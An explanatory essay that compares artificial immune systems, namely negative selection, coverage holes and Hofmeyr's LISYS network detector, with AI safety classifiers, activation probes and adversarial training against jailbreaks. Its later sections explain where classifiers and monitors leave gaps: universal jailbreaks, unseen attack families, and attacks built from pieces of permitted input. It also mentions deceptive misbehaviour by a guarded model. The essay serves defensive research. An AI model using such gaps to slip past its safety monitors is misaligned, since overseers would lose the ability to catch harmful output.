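# Artificial immune systems and the adversarial training of AI safety classifiers

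## Immune systems, computer security and safety classifiers

An artificial immune system is a computer program modelled on how an animal's body recognises infection. Computer scientists built the first ones in the 1990s to detect viruses and intruders on computers. Their main aim was to catch attacks nobody had seen before. The results were mostly disappointing, and the researchers worked out why in unusual detail.

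A safety classifier is a model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags what the system's owner has forbidden. Developers train it on harmless material and known attacks, many of them from people they pay to break the system, and then rely on it to catch attacks they haven't seen. Artificial immune systems for computer security faced a similar problem, so their failures are worth examining one at a time, even though some may not apply to classifiers.

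### How the body recognises a germ

The relevant part of the immune system consists of white blood cells called lymphocytes. B cells produce antibodies, and T cells kill infected cells or direct other cells. Each lymphocyte carries many copies of a single receptor, a protein whose shape fits only some molecules. An antigen is a molecule that a receptor can bind. Most T cells bind peptides, which are short fragments of protein that other cells display on their surfaces.

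Developing lymphocytes make these receptors by cutting and rejoining segments of their receptor genes more or less at random, not by designing them to fit known germs. *Recent advances in understanding RAG deficiencies* estimates that this shuffling can yield around 10<sup>20</sup> different T-cell receptors. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997), using the figures then available, estimates that a vertebrate needs to detect some 10<sup>16</sup> patterns but has only about 10<sup>5</sup> genes to encode its immune system and everything else. A genome of that size could not hold separate instructions for each germ. Random shuffling avoids this limit and also produces receptors for germs that do not exist yet.

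Because the receptors are random, some fit the body's own proteins. T cells therefore go through two rounds of screening as they mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone (Zúñiga, 2026, *To Be or Not to Be*). Positive selection keeps the cells whose receptors can bind to the body's display molecules at all. Negative selection then kills most of those that bind too strongly when the display molecules hold one of the body's own peptides. Forrest and colleagues put the survival rate for the whole process at 2 percent, and add that nobody knew how much of the loss was due to negative selection. An animal cannot simply inherit the result, because its receptors are new. According to *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development*, each individual has to learn at least part of the distinction between self and foreign afresh.

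The screening also lets a small share of the self-reactive cells survive, and Zúñiga reports that some of these become cells that enforce tolerance of the body's own tissue. Shimon Sakaguchi discovered one class of these enforcing cells, the regulatory T cells, in 1995, and shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine for work that began with that discovery. In 1995, many researchers still thought that killing cells in the thymus fully explained tolerance, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025). The designers of the first negative selection algorithm, which dates from 1994, adopted this simpler explanation, which was then standard.

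A mature lymphocyte multiplies when it binds an antigen well and receives the other signals it needs. As B cells multiply, their receptor genes mutate at a high rate. The variants that bind better multiply more, so the antibodies improve over the course of the infection. This account began with Frank Macfarlane Burnet's theory of clonal selection in the 1950s. The first encounter with a germ produces a slow primary response, and a later encounter with the same germ or a similar one produces a faster and stronger secondary response. Vaccination works by triggering the primary response before infection.

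### What security researchers wanted from it

In the 1990s, many virus scanners and intrusion detectors worked by looking for signatures, characteristic patterns that an analyst had extracted from known attacks. These programs left computers open to new attacks because they had something like the immune system's secondary response, to threats it has met before, but lacked anything like its primary response to new ones. Forrest and colleagues compared this to an immune system that protected us only against diseases for which we had been vaccinated, which would be much worse than the one we have. They noted exceptions, such as programs that looked for unusual behaviour.

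They also admired the immune system for its diversity and its layers of defence. Each individual has its own set of receptors, so a germ that evades one animal's defences may not evade another's, whereas computers that run identical protection are all vulnerable to the same attack. They were more willing to tolerate false negatives (harmful events that raise no alarm) than false positives (alarms on harmless events), because another layer may catch what one layer misses.

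To apply the idea to computers, the researchers had to decide what would correspond to the body. In this literature, *self* means the events that a detection system should leave alone, and *nonself* means all other events. Network packets, patterns of memory use and typing rhythms were all candidates. For one of their two prototypes, the group chose system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and built a database of the sequences of six calls that occurred in normal use. For the mail program sendmail, 112 artificial messages produced only 891 distinct sequences. When the researchers compared normal runs of a different program with such a database, 40 to 80 percent of the sequences failed to match. During several common intrusions, generally 1 to 20 percent failed to match, which was lower but still a clear signal. The researchers called the results preliminary,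 and the testbed was small.

The choice of system calls is a choice of *representation*, the form in which an event reaches a detector, and it determines in advance what the detector can distinguish. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that the immune system cannot help against radiation because the body discriminates by peptides. Their prototype similarly discarded the parameters of each call, so an intrusion that changed only the parameters would have looked exactly like self.

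Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, dates the field from a 1994 paper by Forrest, the immunologist Alan Perelson and two others, "Self–Nonself Discrimination in a Computer", the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. What followed was a family of algorithms with no common ancestor in code. There are four main kinds, on the count in *The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection* (2013):

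- Negative selection makes detectors (stored patterns that raise an alarm when an event is similar enough to them) at random and discards every one that matches self.
- Clonal selection copies and mutates the detectors that have matched an attack, so that the response to similar attacks improves.
- Immune network algorithms let detectors stimulate and suppress one another, after a theory of the immunologist Niels Jerne.
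- The dendritic cell algorithm takes its name from cells that respond to tissue damage, and it relies on danger signals, meaning evidence of harm beside or instead of evidence of foreignness.

Faithfulness to biology was neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful algorithm. Engineers found Jerne's theory useful even though it still had no physical evidence behind it when Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin surveyed the field in *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010). The same survey reports that the early algorithms, after a good start, did no better than the best existing methods on the problems researchers tried. In *How Do We Evaluate Artificial Immune Systems?* (2005), Garrett had asked whether the approach was useful and answered "almost". He thought its biggest difficulty was that there were few applications for which it was indisputably the best tool.

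### Safety classifiers and where they sit

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, but users get round these safeguards with ways of prompting called *jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is *universal* if it works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that universal jailbreaks worry them most because making a dangerous substance takes many steps, and a non-expert who cannot check the model's answers needs a method that gives reliable, detailed ones nearly every time.

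A safety classifier is a second line of defence behind the model's own refusals. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, and if it scores the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), it can cut off a harmful answer partway through. The label is often just safe or unsafe, as in *GLiGuard* (2026), which uses one small model to label both prompts and responses. Checking the two separately can miss harm, because an answer may look harmless without its prompt. An exchange classifier checks them together, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adopted one for that reason in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

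The last place is inside the guarded model. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and an *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest form is

$$p = \sigma(w^\top \psi + b),$$

where $\psi$ is the list of activations at some point in the text, $w$ and $b$ are the weights that training sets, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe costs next to nothing to run, because the model has to compute $\psi$ anyway. It is also tied to that model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, describe probes as a standard tool for real-time monitoring, and point out that developers must train a fresh one for each new model and each new area of harm. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) adds two further limits: a probe cannot screen a prompt before the guarded model has begun to process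 it, and it is no use to someone who rents a model without access to its internals.

Developers combine these methods in layers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Errors combine across these layers in the opposite way from the layering that attracted Forrest's group. The first stage can tolerate false positives because the second stage checks flagged exchanges before any refusal. It must avoid false negatives, however, because an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, leaving only the model's own training to refuse as a defense.

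### What red-teaming produces

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures. It produces a set of attacks that work, which can be used in the next round of training, and an estimate of how hard such attacks are to find.

In one example of such an estimate, Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's by a fixed marking scheme. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against a system with separate input and output classifiers, or about 0.019 per thousand. They found 2 in 226,000 queries against an exchange classifier, or about 0.009 per thousand. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours to find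 on average. Participants found only one attack that strong against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The direction is plausible, but the rate rests on two events and could easily have been half or double. The numbers also depend on who is attacking. For a later two-stage version of the system, no participant in the paid programme found a single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question. Expert red-teamers outside the programme, using considerable effort and automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks that the programme's results had not revealed.

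### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks made against it or its earlier versions. In its ideal form it is a problem of minimising a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A} L\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\theta$ its parameters. An example $x$ and its correct label $y$ (harmful or harmless) come from the data $D$. An attack $a$ rewrites the example without changing its correct label, $A$ is the set of attacks the defender wants to withstand, and the loss $L$ is large when the classifier gets the label wrong. From the inside out, the formula takes the highest loss that any attack in $A$ can cause on each example, averages these losses over the data, and chooses the parameters that minimize the average. If the defender could solve this and the remaining loss were small, an adversary's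 choice of attack from $A$ would hardly matter.

Nobody can write down $A$ for jailbreaks, because it would have to contain every rephrasing, disguise, translation and long conversation that leaves the harm of a request intact. In practice the defender uses a finite set $\hat{A}$ instead, made up of the attacks that the red team found and variations on them. For example, one of Wu and Wei's test sets places harmful requests, and harmless versions that differ by a few words, inside 261 wrappers. Of these, 257 are jailbreak templates that were already in public circulation, and the rest are simple encodings. The wrapper does not change the harm of the request, so the label stays the same, as the formula requires. Sharma and colleagues go further and have a language model write new attacks for the training data, but they prompt it with descriptions of known techniques. They add these attacks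 as extra training examples, and their training loss does not include a search for the worst attack.

Since $\hat{A}$ is part of $A$, the worst loss over $A$ is at least as large as the worst loss over $\hat{A}$:

$$\max_{a\in A} L \;\ge\; \max_{a\in \hat{A}} L.$$

The inequality doesn't guarantee the defender any protection against unseen attacks. A classifier can score perfectly on every attack the red team found and have any score on the others. Adversarial training clearly does protect against unseen attacks to some extent, because they resemble the seen ones in ways the classifier can detect. The formula doesn't measure how close that resemblance is.

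### The two side by side

The vocabulary of the immune system carries over to safety classifiers with varying success.

| | In the body | In an artificial immune system | Around an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | the body's own proteins | normal events, such as a program's usual system calls | permitted requests and answers |
| Nonself | foreign proteins | every other event | no exact counterpart: only forbidden content should raise an alarm, however strange the rest |
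| Detector | a lymphocyte with its receptor | a stored pattern | the trained classifier as a whole |
| Thymus | the organ where most self-reactive T cells die | the check of new detectors against self | training on harmless examples, and setting the alarm threshold |
| Memory | a faster response to a germ met before | detectors kept after a match | past attacks in the training data |
| Pathogen | a germ, which evolves without foresight | a virus or an intruder, with a person behind it | a jailbreak, or misbehaviour by the guarded model |

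The main difference is that negative selection learns only from harmless examples, while safety classifiers learn from both harmless and harmful ones. Garrett observes that negative selection has no direct information about nonself, only the assumption that whatever is not self is nonself. A negative selection system is therefore not biased towards past attacks, but it treats harmless novelty as an attack. A safety classifier can learn to let harmless novelty through, but what it learns to treat as harmful depends on which harmful examples people thought to include in the training data.

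*Misbehaviour*, in the last row of the table, is harmful or deceptive conduct that no user asked the AI model for. It involves no outside attacker, so a red team that specialises in jailbreaks may have few examples of it.

Research on artificial immune systems has documented fairly precisely how such defences fail. Some attacks match no permitted detector, the boundary between self and nonself keeps shifting, the number of detectors becomes unmanageable, memory helps only against attacks that resemble past ones, and attackers study the defence. Some of these failures may come from learning only on harmless examples, in which case safety classifiers avoid them. Others may come from a fixed representation and a finite sample, which safety classifiers also have. Which failures carry over, and how far does training on attacks found by a red team protect against jailbreaks and misbehaviour that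 nobody has seen?

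## Negative selection

Negative selection was the earliest of these algorithms and came with the boldest claims about unseen attacks. In *Negative Selection Algorithms*, Textor counts it among the one-class classifiers because it learns only from harmless examples. One-class classifiers train on a single category and then determine whether a new item belongs to it.

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues introduced negative selection in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994) to detect changes to stored data, such as those a virus makes when it infects a program file. Checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents, already did this very reliably. Negative selection also made it possible to divide the checking among many computers, give each one different detectors, and trade reliability against computation. In *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, D'haeseleer, Forrest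 and Helman added that the method might suit noisy data and continuous streams of activity. They acknowledged that special-purpose tools might be more efficient against known attacks, and offered negative selection as a safety net for changes that would otherwise go undetected.

### How the algorithm works

The defender writes the data as one long string of symbols, usually bits, and cuts it into segments of equal length. These segments are self. The program then does the following:

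1. It generates a random string of the same length as the segments.
2. It compares this candidate with every self segment, discards it if it matches any of them, and otherwise keeps it as a detector.
3. It repeats these two steps until it has enough detectors.
4. From then on, it regularly compares the data with the detectors. No detector matched the original data, so any match means that something has changed.

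The data must be clean at the start, because the program would treat a virus already in the file as self. The method also can't detect deletions, since removing a segment leaves nothing new for a detector to match. It is stricter than the thymus in one respect, because it compares every candidate detector with every self segment, whereas a developing T cell meets only a limited number of the body's peptides. Estimates of that number in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* range from about a thousand to a hundred thousand.

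The number of strings a detector covers depends on the matching rule. If a detector had to be identical to the string it detects, a 32-bit detector would cover only one of about 4.3 billion possible strings. Forrest's group therefore used a looser rule called *r-contiguous* matching, in which two strings match if they have the same symbols in at least $r$ adjacent positions. The lower $r$ is, the more strings each detector covers.

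The matching rule comes from theoretical immunology. In *Predicting the Size of the T-Cell Receptor and Antibody Combining Region*, Percus, Percus and Perelson (1993) estimated that the part of a receptor that touches its target should have about 15 residues (the building blocks of a protein), in agreement with experiment. Forrest and colleagues called both the matching rule and the equal-length segments arbitrary decisions that kept the mathematics simple, and suspected that other rules might suit computers better.

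Their smallest example protects the 16-bit string 1011011100110000. Splitting it into four-bit segments gives the self strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The threshold $r$ is 2, and the program draws the candidates 1000, 1100 and 1101. The table gives the longest run of adjacent positions in which each pair of strings agrees.

| Candidate | 1011 | 0111 | 0011 | 0000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
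| 1000 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | discarded |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | discarded |
| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | kept |

The candidate 1101 agrees with 1011 only in the first and last positions, which are not adjacent, so the strings do not match. If a virus changes the segment 0000 to 0001, the detector 1101 agrees with the new segment in the last two positions, and the program raises an alarm. If the virus changes the segment to 0010 instead, the detector does not agree with it in any position, and the program misses the change.

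This detector matches 8 of the 12 nonself strings. Generating more detectors would not help, because 1101 is the only four-bit string that passes the check against self. The other four nonself strings (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010) are *holes*, meaning that no permitted detector can match them.

### How many detectors it takes

The first quantity to work out is $P_M$, the probability that two random strings match. Let the strings have length $l$ and an alphabet of $m$ symbols. They agree in any one position with probability $1/m$, so they agree in $r$ particular adjacent positions with probability $m^{-r}$. A run of agreement can start at the first position. It can also start at any of the next $l-r$ positions, provided that the strings disagree just before it, which has probability $(m-1)/m$. Adding up the possibilities gives

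$$P_M \approx m^{-r}\left[\frac{(l-r)(m-1)}{m}+1\right].$$

The result is approximate because it counts a pair of strings twice if they have two separate runs, which rarely happens when $m^{-r}$ is small. In their main tests, Forrest and colleagues used 32-bit strings ($m=2$) and a threshold of 8. The formula gives 13/256, or about 0.051, and the exact value is 0.0502. Each detector matches about a twentieth of all 32-bit strings, or more than 200 million.

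A random change escapes one detector with probability $1-P_M$. If the detectors are independent, it escapes all $N_R$ of them with probability

$$P_f = (1-P_M)^{N_R}.$$

With 46 detectors this comes to 0.094, so the system should miss a random change about 9 percent of the time. The formula doesn't include the size of the protected data, so by this calculation the same 46 detectors would work equally well for a small file and a large one.

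The size of self does matter when the program generates the detectors. A candidate survives only if it matches none of the $N_S$ self strings, which has probability $(1-P_M)^{N_S}$. To end up with $N_R$ detectors, the program needs $N_R/(1-P_M)^{N_S}$ candidates on average. For small $P_M$, the formula for $P_f$ gives $N_R \approx -\ln P_f/P_M$. The number of candidates is therefore

$$N_{R_0} = \frac{-\ln P_f}{P_M\,(1-P_M)^{N_S}}.$$

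With 128 self strings of 32 bits each, only 512 bytes of data, about one candidate in 730 survives. Theory predicts that producing 46 detectors takes about 33,600 candidates, and the experiments averaged 34,915. With 8 self strings, 69 candidates were enough. Forrest and colleagues identified this exponential growth in candidates as the method's main limitation, but they saw some use in it because an attacker who altered a file would struggle to compute a new set of detectors that hid the change.

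A defender can reduce the number of candidate detectors they must generate by making the detectors more specific. This number is lowest when $P_M$ is about $1/N_S$, and for 128 self strings it would fall to about 800. The defender would then need to keep about 295 detectors instead of 46, and would need more as the number of self strings grew.

Immunologists have derived the same relation for T cells. According to *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, the number of different receptors the body must produce before negative selection depends very strongly on the number of different self molecules, but only weakly on the acceptable probability that a pathogen escapes detection.

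Forrest and colleagues tested the theory by repeating an experiment 1,000 times for each size of self. In each run, they generated random self strings, produced 46 detectors, replaced one self string with a random string, and recorded whether any detector matched the new string. With 8 self strings, the detectors missed 8.5 percent of the changes, close to the predicted 9.4 percent. With 128, they missed 15.7 percent. D'haeseleer and colleagues explain that such gaps arise because a larger self leaves fewer permitted detectors, so the ones the program picks overlap more and cover less than independent detectors would.

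The formulas assume that self is a random collection of strings and that a change to it produces a random string. Neither assumption holds for real programs and attacks. Program code is full of repetition, so detectors take less computation to generate than the theory predicts. The assumption about changes matters more for security because an attacker can choose the change.

### The promises of 1994

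Forrest and colleagues wanted to copy the diversity of immune systems by giving every protected site its own detectors. They accepted that each site would detect an intrusion only with some probability, because this kept the resources needed per site low. They also wanted the detectors to respond to any departure from self, not only to the signatures of known viruses.

If $N_t$ sites have independent detectors, the probability that all of them miss a change is

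$$P_{\text{all miss}} = (P_f)^{N_t}.$$

With the settings above, ten sites with five detectors each would all miss a change about 7.6 percent of the time, slightly better than one site with 46 detectors. However, each site alone would miss it 77 percent of the time. The arrangement protects a network well only if the change reaches many sites and an alarm at one leads to action at the others. The sites' misses must also be independent, which they are not if all the sites share a hole.

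Safety classifiers usually lack this kind of diversity. A company that trains one classifier and runs it on all its traffic has $N_t = 1$, however many servers it uses. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier in one conversation can get past it in the others.

Negative selection had a calculation to support its promise of detecting novel attacks, and adversarial training does not. If nonself strings arrive at random, $P_f$ is the expected fraction that the detectors will miss, even if nobody has seen any of the strings before. But this is an average over all possible strings, few of which are attacks. An attacker needs only one harmful string that the detectors miss, so a 9 percent miss rate for random changes doesn't imply a 9 percent miss rate for attacks.

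### Tests on viruses

In the same paper, Forrest and colleagues also tested real programs. In one experiment they used Timid, a simple virus that alters the first five bytes of a program file and adds about 300 bytes at the end. They generated detectors for a small program supplied with DOS, let the virus infect it, and compared the infected file with the detectors. The program gave 655 self strings of 32 bits, and the threshold $r$ was 9. In 100 trials at each setting, two detectors missed the infection 27 percent of the time, five missed it 11 percent and eight missed it 1 percent. Ten detectors caught it in every trial.

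Ten detectors with this threshold would miss a single random string about 78 percent of the time. They caught the virus because it left about 76 nonself strings in the file, and matching any one of them was enough. If those strings had behaved like independent random ones, two detectors would have missed the infection only about 2 percent of the time, but they missed it more often.

Generating the detectors also took far fewer candidates than the theory predicts. Ten detectors would have required about 100 million candidates for 655 random self strings, but they took about 7,300 for the real file. Forrest and colleagues suggested that the algorithm did much better in practice than in theory because real programs are not random and most of the modifications they tested were large.

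They found small changes harder to detect. In a test on compiled programs written as strings of instructions, they changed one of about 1,200 instructions. Fifty detectors caught the change 38 percent of the time, and a hundred caught it 76 percent. When they instead added a short loop to the source code, which shifted all the later instructions, two detectors caught the change 74 percent of the time.

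These results support the claim that the method can detect a virus it has not seen before, but a checksum can also do this for any file that should stay the same. Negative selection would be more useful if it also worked where normal activity varies and there is no exact copy to compare it against.

### Hofmeyr's network system

The best-known attempt at negative selection is a system for detecting intrusions on a computer network. Hofmeyr built and tested it at the University of New Mexico and described it in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* (1999). Hofmeyr and Forrest (1999) named it LISYS, for "Lightweight Intrusion detection SYStem".

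In this system, self is the set of connections that normally occur on the network. Hofmeyr represented each connection as a string of 49 bits. Eight bits identify a computer on the local network, 32 identify the computer at the other end, one records which of the two is the server, and eight give the type of service, such as mail or remote login. The string does not include the data the computers send each other.

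Hofmeyr collected the traffic of 50 computers for 50 days. He removed connections to web and file servers because new visitors constantly connect to them, so their traffic has no stable normal pattern. He also removed some other irregular traffic, including that of a computer an administrator used to scan the network at random. This left 1.5 million connection strings. He used the first 43 days as training data, which contained only 3,763 different strings because most connections recur. He used the last seven days to measure false alarms.

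The detection system had 50 sites, one for each computer, all simulated on a single machine. Each site had 100 detectors, with a matching threshold of 12. Each site scrambled the strings in its own way before matching them, to reduce the number of holes. Detectors were again easier to generate because real traffic is regular. At one setting, generating a detector took about 6,200 attempts when self was random and about 4 when self was the real traffic.

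By the 1994 formulas, the 100 detectors at one site would miss about 62 percent of random strings, while all 5,000 together would miss almost none. The sites could pool their detectors because they were on a broadcast network, where every computer receives all the traffic. Hofmeyr acknowledged that the distributed design would need changes to work on a switched network, where each computer receives only its own traffic.

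Hofmeyr limited false alarms by requiring a detector to match several times within a set period before it raised an alarm. This suits attacks that produce bursts of similar connections. *Immunity by Design*, by Hofmeyr and Forrest, describes a fuller version of the system in which detectors also had a limited lifespan. New random detectors replaced them after passing a period of negative selection on live traffic, so the gaps in coverage kept moving. A detector that raised an alarm was deleted unless a human operator confirmed the alarm, and a confirmed detector could become a long-lived memory detector.

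Hofmeyr tested detection on seven real incidents from the same 50 days. The table shows what the intruders did in each incident and the share of nonself strings the system detected when an alarm required ten matches.

| Incident | What the intruders did | Nonself strings detected |
|---|---|---|
| Address probing | used a compromised internal computer to contact about 4,500 outside computers | 89% |
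| Port scan | tried every service on 33 internal computers | 93% |
| Limited probing 1 | tried four services on 35 internal computers | 95% |
| Limited probing 2 | tried three services on 30 internal computers | 86% |
| Limited probing 3 | repeatedly tried three services on one internal computer | 85% |
| Single-service probing 1 | tried one service on 30 internal computers | 56% |
| Single-service probing 2 | tried one service on 30 internal computers | 65% |

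Hofmeyr counted an incident as detected if the system flagged any of its nonself strings, and by that standard the system detected all seven incidents. When a single match was enough to raise an alarm, the system detected every nonself string in all seven, but it also raised many more false alarms.

This is a success for a system that had never been given an example of an attack. It is limited evidence about novel attacks, mainly because all seven incidents consisted of probes, in which an intruder tries many computers or services to find a weak one. A probe creates connections between computers that do not normally communicate, and Hofmeyr's representation showed exactly these unusual connections. Even in the incident with a compromised computer, the activity he describes is the probing that followed the break-in, so the result does not show that the system would have noticed the break-in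 itself.

The detectors had not encountered these attacks before, but the intruders used known methods. Several intruders were looking for flaws that had become public within the previous six months. The system treats a known method as novel if it comes from an unfamiliar address, but it accepts an entirely new method over a familiar connection as part of self. Hofmeyr listed this among its limitations, and added that the system would also miss any attack on the web servers whose traffic he had removed.

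Tests of safety classifiers can be ambiguous in the same way. A jailbreak prompt may be absent from the training data but still belong to a familiar *attack family*, a group of attacks that share the same trick. Success on such prompts shows that the classifier can recognise new wording of a known trick, but gives little evidence that it can recognise a new one.

Hofmeyr extracted the incidents from the traffic by hand, so the test could include only attacks that a person had recognised. If an attack had gone unnoticed during the 43 days of training, its connections would have become part of self, and the system would have learned to ignore them. The test also included only seven incidents. Even if they were a random sample of all attacks, a system that detected 65 percent of attacks would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all seven.

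Forrest, Balthrop and colleagues (2002), in *Computation in the Wild*, later tested a simplified version of LISYS on a network of six computers. They used a standard security tool to generate three groups of attacks. In the first group, the system detected an attempt to overload another computer and an attack on a file-transfer service. In the second group, two port scans, it found nothing unusual during the first half but raised clusters of alarms during the second half. It detected the third group, a full scan of several computers, very clearly.

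Most of these attacks were again probes. The researchers argued that this did not make the test too easy, because an intruder would typically probe before attacking, and the attack would create more traffic for the system to detect. This is a fair defence of LISYS as an early warning system, but it doesn't apply to an intruder who already knows where to go and gets there through a normal connection. The researchers concluded that the design was effective against "certain classes of network intrusions", a narrower claim than the 1994 aim of detecting any foreign activity.

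## Holes in coverage

A negative selection system keeps only a random sample of the detectors that pass the check against self, so it may miss an attack that a detector outside the sample would have matched. Generating more detectors will eventually fill this kind of gap. It won't fill a *hole*, because every detector that matches a hole also matches self and so fails the check.

Hofmeyr states the condition exactly. If $S$ is the set of self strings, a nonself string $h$ is a hole when

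$$\text{for every detector } d \text{ that matches } h,\ \text{some } s \in S \text{ also matches } d.$$

### A worked example

In an example with four-bit strings, the r-contiguous rule with $r = 3$ matches two strings if they agree in at least three adjacent positions. Self consists of 0111 and 1110, and the attack is 0110. Only three strings match the attack.

| Detector | Where it agrees with the attack 0110 | Self strings it also matches |
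|---|---|---|
| 0110 | all four positions | 0111 and 1110 |
| 0111 | the first three positions | 0111 |
| 1110 | the last three positions | 1110 |

The program has to discard all three, so 0110 is a hole. Twelve of the 16 possible strings pass the check against self, and a defender who kept all twelve as detectors would catch every nonself string except 0110 and 1111.

Many holes are easy to recognise from their windows, the runs of $r$ adjacent bits in a string. A nonself string is a hole if each of its windows occurs at the same place in some self string. Any detector that matches the nonself string agrees with it on at least one window, so it also matches the self string that shares that window at that place. In the example, the attack's first window, 011, is also the first window of the self string 0111, and its last window, 110, is also the last window of 1110.

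Some holes do not meet this condition. In the four-segment example from the previous section, where $r$ was 2, the string 0010 is a hole even though no self string ends in 10. Any detector that ends in 10 has a 1 in third place, so its middle two bits are 01 or 11. Both pairs occur in the middle of self strings, so the detector fails the check.

Holes under this rule come from pairs of self strings that partly agree. D'haeseleer and colleagues showed in 1996 that when two self strings share $r-1$ adjacent bits, swapping the bits after the shared part can produce two holes. For example, 0111 and 1110 share 11 in the middle, and swapping their last bits gives 0110 and 1111. Chromosomes exchange segments in a similar way, and *The Crossover Closure and Partial Match Detection* uses the term "crossover closure" for the rule that generates such strings from self.

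Other matching rules have holes too. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, prove that holes can exist under any practical rule in which every detector matches the same number of strings. For any string $h$, we can take each detector that matches $h$ and add to self another string that the detector matches. Every detector that matches $h$ then also matches self, so $h$ is a hole. This proves only that some self set makes $h$ a hole; whether a real one does depends on which strings it contains.

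### A floor under the miss rate

Holes limit how far additional detectors can reduce the miss rate $P_f$. If $N_H$ of the $N_N$ nonself strings are holes, then

$$P_f \;\ge\; \frac{N_H}{N_N}.$$

D'haeseleer and colleagues counted the holes left by 250 random self strings of 16 bits each, at different matching thresholds.

| Threshold $r$ | Detectors needed for a 10% miss rate, ignoring holes | Detectors that cover everything coverable | Holes | Share of nonself strings |
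|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 589 | 793 | 634 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 262 | 320 | 4,438 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 118 | 88 | 21,076 | 32% |

With a lower threshold the defender needs fewer detectors, but each self string also rules out more candidate detectors, and the number of holes rises steeply. At a threshold of 8, 88 well-placed detectors cover everything that any detector can cover, but they still miss almost a third of random strings. The formula from the previous section predicts that 118 detectors will miss only a tenth.

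Spreading detectors over many computers does not remove the holes, because computers with the same self and matching rule have the same holes. Replacing old detectors with new ones, as Hofmeyr's network system did, changes where the gaps are but does not remove the holes.

### Attacks made from pieces of self

Forrest and colleagues, who invented negative selection, pointed out in their 1994 paper that someone could defeat the algorithm with a virus composed from a subset of self, presumably in a different order. If the virus used only whole segments that the protected file already contained, every segment of the infected file would be self, and no detector could match any of them.

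The 16-bit file in their own example has four different segments, which can stand in 24 different orders. Detectors that receive the segments one at a time cannot distinguish the original file from the other 23. For a file of $N_S$ segments in which the different segments occur $N_1, N_2, \dots, N_k$ times, D'haeseleer and colleagues give the number of indistinguishable files as

$$\frac{N_S!}{N_1!\,N_2!\cdots N_k!}.$$

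A reordered file is harder to detect than the attack 0110. That attack differs from every self string, so a detector that required agreement in all four positions would catch it. Reordering changes nothing that the detectors receive, so no matching rule could help, and the defender has to change the representation. Forrest and colleagues thought that a virus that worked by reordering would be very difficult to write. They suggested cutting the file into segments of a different length at each site, so that few pieces of code would count as self at every site.

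### Holes spare harmless events

The 1997 paper also remarks that holes can be "a blessing instead of a curse". A defender can rarely collect every harmless event before training ends. If 0110 in the example above is a harmless connection that nobody made during training, the hole prevents a false alarm. The program would treat 0110 the same way if it were harmful, because it cannot distinguish the two cases.

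Holes arise from combinations of self strings, so they tend to lie close to self. Harmless events missing from the training data are likely to lie there too. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert say that holes must represent self the system has not yet seen, and call them generalisation regions. That is a sensible requirement for a good representation, but an attacker has no reason to keep attacks out of the holes.

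How often a hole hides an attack depends on what the system protects. According to D'haeseleer and colleagues, small departures from a program's normal behaviour are probably acceptable, so holes suit a system that monitors behaviour. Holes are a bigger problem when the system looks for viruses in program files. Viral code and legitimate code both consist of short machine instructions, so a piece of a virus resembles self more than a random string does, and a hole is more likely to hide it. Tests on random strings therefore underestimate the miss rate for virus detection, the first application that Forrest and colleagues tested.

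Holes can occur whether a system stores descriptions of self or of nonself. *A Formal Framework for Positive and Negative Detection Schemes* (Esponda, Forrest and Helman, 2004) distinguishes negative detection, which represents anomalous patterns, from positive detection, which represents allowed ones. A positive system that accepted every string whose three-bit windows all occurred in self would also accept 0110. Any system that learns from a sample and tolerates harmless novelty has to accept some events it has never seen, and some of those may be attacks.

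### Several representations

A defender can remove many holes by showing the same events to different detectors in different forms. Reordering the bits is the simplest method. Suppose a second site puts the original bits of each string in the example in the order 1, 4, 2, 3.

| | Original order | Order 1-4-2-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 0111 | 0111 |
| Self | 1110 | 1011 |
| Attack | 0110 | 0011 |

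The detector 0010 now works. It agrees with the rearranged attack in the first three positions. It agrees with 0111 only in two separate positions and with 1011 only in the middle two, so it passes the check against self. The other hole, 1111, disappears too, and in this small example the new order creates no new holes. Larger examples usually have some holes in every order, but an attack escapes the whole system only if it is a hole in every representation the system uses.

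Forrest and colleagues compared this kind of variety to that of MHC molecules, which cells use to display peptides to T cells. Each type of MHC molecule binds only some peptides, and the genes for these molecules vary greatly between individuals, so one person's cells may display a peptide that another's do not. In animals this variety protects the population more than the individual. Hofmeyr's sites all received the same network traffic, so a site with a suitable representation could raise the alarm for the others.

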